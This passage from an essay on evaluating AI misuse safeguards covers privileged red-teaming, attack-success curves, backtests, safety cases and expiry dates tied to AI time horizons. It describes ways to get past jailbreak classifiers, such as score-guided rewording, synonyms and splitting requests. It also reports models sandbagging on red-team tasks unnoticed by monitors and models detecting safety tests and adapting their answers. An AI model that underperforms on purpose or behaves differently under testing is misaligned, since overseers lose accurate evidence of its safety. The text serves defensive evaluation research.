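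Exempting testers from bans needs more care, because bans are part of the defense. But testers who keep losing accounts spend less time attacking, which makes the results erratic. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds the time a real attacker would need to replace it. A separate red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

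Suppose a tester needs 40 hours to defeat the other safeguards and would have lost 25 accounts to bans, each of which takes 8 hours to replace. The estimated effort is 240 hours, 200 of them due to bans. Clymer and colleagues say a developer needs to measure the replacement time only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems too optimistic when attackers are improving. If better tools for faking identities cut the replacement time to one hour, the total falls to 65 hours, even though the checks have not changed.

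Testers must also have a reason to try hard. In the example, contractors earn a large bonus for evading the safeguards and own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. It also avoids training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the same repair process that runs after release. Otherwise the test would mainly measure how well the safeguards resist those particular testers.

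### Whether access can replace skill

Privileged testing assumes that an advantage in access can make up for a disadvantage in skill. In the earlier notation, let A_now be the attacks that today's testers can find with their privileges, and A_later the attacks that later attackers can find without them. The test is cautious enough if

R(A_now) ≥ R(A_later).

Testers do not have to find the same attacks as later attackers. They only have to succeed at least as often.

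A test can plausibly stand in for a stronger attacker when the attack is mostly a search for wording that gets past a classifier. A tester who sees the classifier's score knows whether each rewording came closer to getting through. An outsider who sees only refusals needs many more attempts, or much better judgment, to learn the same thing.

Earlier results give a rough idea of how much access helps an attacker. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack a description of the MELON defense, its success rate rose from 76 to 95 percent, a sixfold increase in the odds of success. On the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker would get the same increase by raising its exam score from about 32 to 62 percent. This comparison mixes different kinds of attack and different targets, so it only illustrates the calculation. Testers could make both measurements on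 one target to find out whether their access helps more than the skill it is supposed to replace. Access sometimes gives no advantage, as in Shkolnikov's experiment, where an attacker with a copy of the defense did no better than one who saw only the outputs.

Access helps testers least when they haven't thought of an attack that works. Carlini and Wagner had complete access to the most resistant detector they studied, but their first adaptive attack on it failed. The designers of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues weakened also had complete access, but they had missed the attacks that worked.

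Suppose the publisher of the detective-novel assistant gives testers the list of words its classifier looks for. They will quickly find synonyms that a patient outsider would have found later. But if the classifier would also miss a request for the opening of a sequel in which the culprit is already in prison, the word list does not help testers who never think of asking for a sequel. Privileges are therefore a good substitute for time, attempts and computing power, a less reliable one for skill, and a poor one for invention.

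### Stronger attackers and weaker defenses

A developer can use AI models to attack its safeguards, so that it depends less on humans to think of attacks. It can remove the models' refusals, run them for longer than most criminals could afford, and use models it has not yet released. Open-weight models tend to reach similar capability some months later, so this imitates near-future attackers fairly directly.

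The test works only if the attacking model performs as well as it can. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A failed attack by such a model is weak evidence that the safeguard is strong. Testers can check for underperformance by hiding a weakness of known difficulty in a copy of the system and seeing whether the attacking model finds it, although a model that recognizes the check may perform better on it than in the real test.

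In November 2026, AISI published a case study in which tests of monitors were misleading because of how the attack policy was selected. An attack policy is the rule a simulated attacker uses to decide what to try.

Testers can also weaken the target instead of strengthening the attackers. In the earlier example of a safety margin, the classifier blocked every request it scored above 50. A trick that lowered scores by 20 points failed on a dangerous request that would normally score 85, because the request still scored 65. If the developer raises the blocking point to 70, the same request gets through. This predicts what a trick that lowers scores by 40 points would do to the real system, before anyone has invented one. The prediction covers only attacks that work by lowering the score. An attacker who splits the request into harmless pieces may not need to lower it.

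A more drastic version switches off a whole layer, as if a future attacker had defeated it. If the ASR then rises from 1 to 60 percent, nearly all the protection depends on that layer, and a single new attack method could remove that protection.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that testing layers separately finds weaknesses earlier and more precisely, while testing them together gives a clearer picture of real use. Separate results also limit how often attackers can beat the layers combined, because a successful attack must get past each one. If attackers of a given strength beat one layer at most 8 percent of the time and another at most 20 percent, they should beat the two together at most 8 percent of the time. A developer planning for stronger attackers should use the 8 percent, not the 1.6 percent it would get by assuming that the layers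 fail independently.

Even that limit depends on the layers not interfering with one another. The Forum warns that parts that work correctly alone can create new vulnerabilities when combined. Anthropic's prototype had a fault of this general kind in the software around its output classifier.

Repair is also a layer, but it is hard to test because successful jailbreaks may be too rare to trigger it often. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of each jailbreak that testers find and giving each variation to a different tester. The developer can then see how far the testers get before repairs stop them, without waiting for them to find many separate jailbreaks.

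### A series of attackers

Testing with one stand-in gives one point on a curve. If the developer varies the attacking model, the budget and the number of attempts, it can fit the curves described earlier for compute, attempts and skill, and extend them to stronger attackers. The weakest attackers in the series can be cheap to simulate. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques and still answer harmless requests. The scores are useful for comparing models, but a high score by itself doesn't show whether refusals hold against attackers who use uncommon techniques.

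Before testers trust a curve extended to stronger attackers, they can leave their strongest attacker out of the fit and predict its result from the weaker ones. If that prediction fails, they should not extend the curve to attackers stronger than any they can test. This check takes almost no extra work, since they need the measurements anyway.

Comparing attackers also requires a common scale of ability, and such scales become outdated as models improve. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for measuring hacking skill. Once several models complete the hardest range, it can no longer be used to tell which is the stronger attacker.

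### Scoring last year's forecast

A backtest tries a forecasting method on a past period whose outcome can now be checked. The developer keeps a complete copy of last year's system, along with a written forecast of how it would do against attackers a year later. The developer then attacks the copy with this year's tools and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose last year's test gave an ASR of 2 percent, the developer forecast 6 percent for this year, and the backtest gives 15 percent. The developer expected the odds of success to grow about 3.1-fold, but they grew 8.6-fold. If this year's new safeguards start at 1 percent, the old method would forecast 3.1 percent for next year, while the observed growth implies 8 percent. One backtest is only one observation, but it measures how fast attackers improve, which the developer had previously guessed.

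The copy has to include the classifiers, thresholds and surrounding software as well as the model. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often change their systems without reporting it, so outsiders usually cannot make such a copy. The developer should also separately count attacks that use published jailbreaks, because they show what would happen to a safeguard nobody repaired and would overstate the danger to one that its developer keeps repairing. No company appears to have published a backtest of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* proposes something related, a running record of how well developers predicted their models' capabilities.

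Forecasts of AI ability show how such scoring can go wrong. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January forecast, made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

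In November, however, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median. Its tasks were new and harder, so it is unclear whether the forecast was good or the scale had changed. A developer that wants to score its own forecasts should therefore keep the requests, the judge and the number of attempts the same.

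### From red-team hours to estimated risk

A developer needs more than an attack success rate to decide whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives steps for making that decision. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards. Next it gathers evidence that they suffice, and third parties either produce some of that evidence or review it. It also plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

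The result of this process is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to do serious harm from cases based on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues show how a case of the latter kind can turn red-team effort into an estimate of risk:

1. Testers try to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each tester has after a given amount of time, and grades every answer against what an unprotected model would give.
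2. The developer adds the time lost to bans, combines the testers' results, and fits a trend. The trend gives E(r), the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.
3. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given time with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same chance takes E(r) longer to reach.
4. Experts also estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they would persist, and how much damage a success would do. Multiplying attempts, average chance of success and damage gives the expected harm. Subtracting the harm expected without the model leaves the risk that the model adds.

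If Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time, the third step is

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The table shows an invented case. Ten people a year make an attempt, and each has a 5 percent chance of success after finishing the necessary work and no chance before then. The share willing to spend at least t weeks is e^(−t/10).

| Situation | Weeks of work | Weeks of evading safeguards | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
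|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 40 | 0 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Unprotected model | 10 | 0 | 37% | 0.18 |
| Safeguards, attackers as tested | 10 | 15 | 8% | 0.04 |
| Attackers evade twice as fast | 10 | 7.5 | 17% | 0.09 |
| Attackers evade ten times as fast | 10 | 1.5 | 32% | 0.16 |

The safeguards remove about 80 percent of the risk the model adds when attackers are like the testers, but only about 15 percent when attackers evade them ten times as fast. A developer can calculate the lower rows before such attackers exist and see how much faster attackers would have to become before the risk passed its limit.

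Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose cautious values for each input. But in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI expects some users to need stricter thresholds than others, and Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to raising false alarms.

The argument requires that the model behave in testing as it does in use, a premise that has weakened since 2025. Clymer and colleagues defended it partly on the grounds that language models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably. According to a December 2026 headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI found that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, a real attacker would need less time than the red team's hours suggest.

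### What should reopen the decision

Clymer and colleagues treat approval as temporary and reopen the decision if the estimated risk rises toward the limit. AISI lists further reasons to revisit the case, including new routes to harm, clever new jailbreaks, and progress that makes the parts of an attack that don't involve AI easier. A change to the safeguards should also count. METR's *Safety Security Framework* has a section on reassessment after material changes, and Anthropic's large reduction in biology interventions on Fable 5 in August 2026 seems to qualify.

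OpenAI's published rules include several parts of this process. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of models with High dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and top leadership can reject the advice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges.

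OpenAI's 2026 documents extend these rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes incident response and separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI also applies the stand-in method by attacking each new model with its latest internal attackers.

The rules were tested that summer, when greater model capability, rather than a new jailbreak, reopened the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement-learning run would resume. It was also unclear whether the next version of the framework would make the emergency measures permanent.

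A promise to reassess when evidence emerges works only if someone is assigned to look for that evidence. A fixed date would require a reassessment even if nobody had reported a problem. An outside review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, concluded that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their biology safeguards were robust, but not a full safety case.

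### Working out an expiry date

METR's measurements give one way to choose a date. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. After t months, they will have grown by a factor of

2^(t/3.6),

which is about 10 after a year. If the longest horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, it would be about 270 hours a year later, or almost seven working weeks. A safeguard meant to last a year should therefore face a stand-in for attackers with horizons ten times as long as today's. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares with the recent trend, the factor would be only 3.3.

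To convert horizons into a date, the developer also needs to know how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with horizon. Suppose the developer can tolerate an ASR of 3 percent, and a test with the best attacking model available gives 1 percent. The table shows how long the safeguard would last under three made-up relationships between horizon and ASR.

| Growth in the odds of success when the horizon grows tenfold | Months until the ASR reaches 3% |
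|---|---|
| 2-fold | 19 |
| 5-fold | 8 |
| 20-fold | 4.5 |

Nobody appears to have measured this response for a commercial system, but a developer could estimate it by attacking its safeguards with several models of known horizon. It should then shorten the approval period by the time it needs to make repairs. If the odds grow fivefold and repairs take a month, approval should expire after seven months. A developer worried only about people using open-weight models could extend the period by the months those models need to catch up.

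The trend is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A change of 10 percent would put a year's growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An expiry date depends on growth, so an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias from METR using more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

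A time horizon is a rough proxy for attack strength. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the method estimates how long human experts take on each task and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The tasks largely involve software, whereas many jailbreaks depend on persuasion and deceit, so a time horizon may predict how well a model writes attack programs better than how well it persuades another model. It also describes general ability and can miss the effects of specialized training, such as the training that made GPT-Red a much better attacker than GPT-5.5.

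Equal growth in time horizons also need not mean equal growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that estimated the response from older, weaker attackers could get the wrong date.

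The date should therefore be a deadline that some events can bring forward. Examples are the release of a much stronger open-weight model and the publication of an attack on a similar safeguard.

### Methods nobody has thought of

One objection is that no stand-in can use a method that does not exist yet. Rando and colleagues give two reasons to take this seriously. Automated search covers only a small part of the possible attacks, and most defenses rest on no principle from which their security could be calculated. A defense that stops every attack by privileged testers could therefore still fail completely a week later.

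The objection is right that a test can't provide certainty, but it can support weaker conclusions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's success on a task proves it can do that task, and that results on some tasks in a set allow statistical predictions about the others. Similarly, a successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, and a long series of failed attacks lets us estimate an upper limit on how often similar attackers using similar methods will succeed.

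Testers can estimate how likely the next successful attack is to use a method they haven't seen. Suppose they sort 200 successful attacks by method and find 10 methods that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 10 in 200, or 5 percent. If nearly every success used a different method, the estimate would be close to 100 percent, and the testers would have missed most of what works. The estimate also applies only to attackers like those in the test, so a new generation of attacking models would require a new sample.

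A developer can also prepare for an unknown method without guessing what it is. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and calculate how long the risk takes to pass the limit. With their example figures it takes three months, because the attackers they consider need weeks or months of help. A developer that can restrict access within one month would stay below the limit whatever the jailbreak was. Clymer and colleagues recommend practicing the response before release. The developer could declare the safeguards broken without warning and measure how long its staff take to notice and to restrict access.

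Like rapid repair, this works only if the harm is slow and the developer can still withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open question. For those harms, a developer that cannot rule out a sudden failure has to limit who can use the model or keep the dangerous ability out of it.
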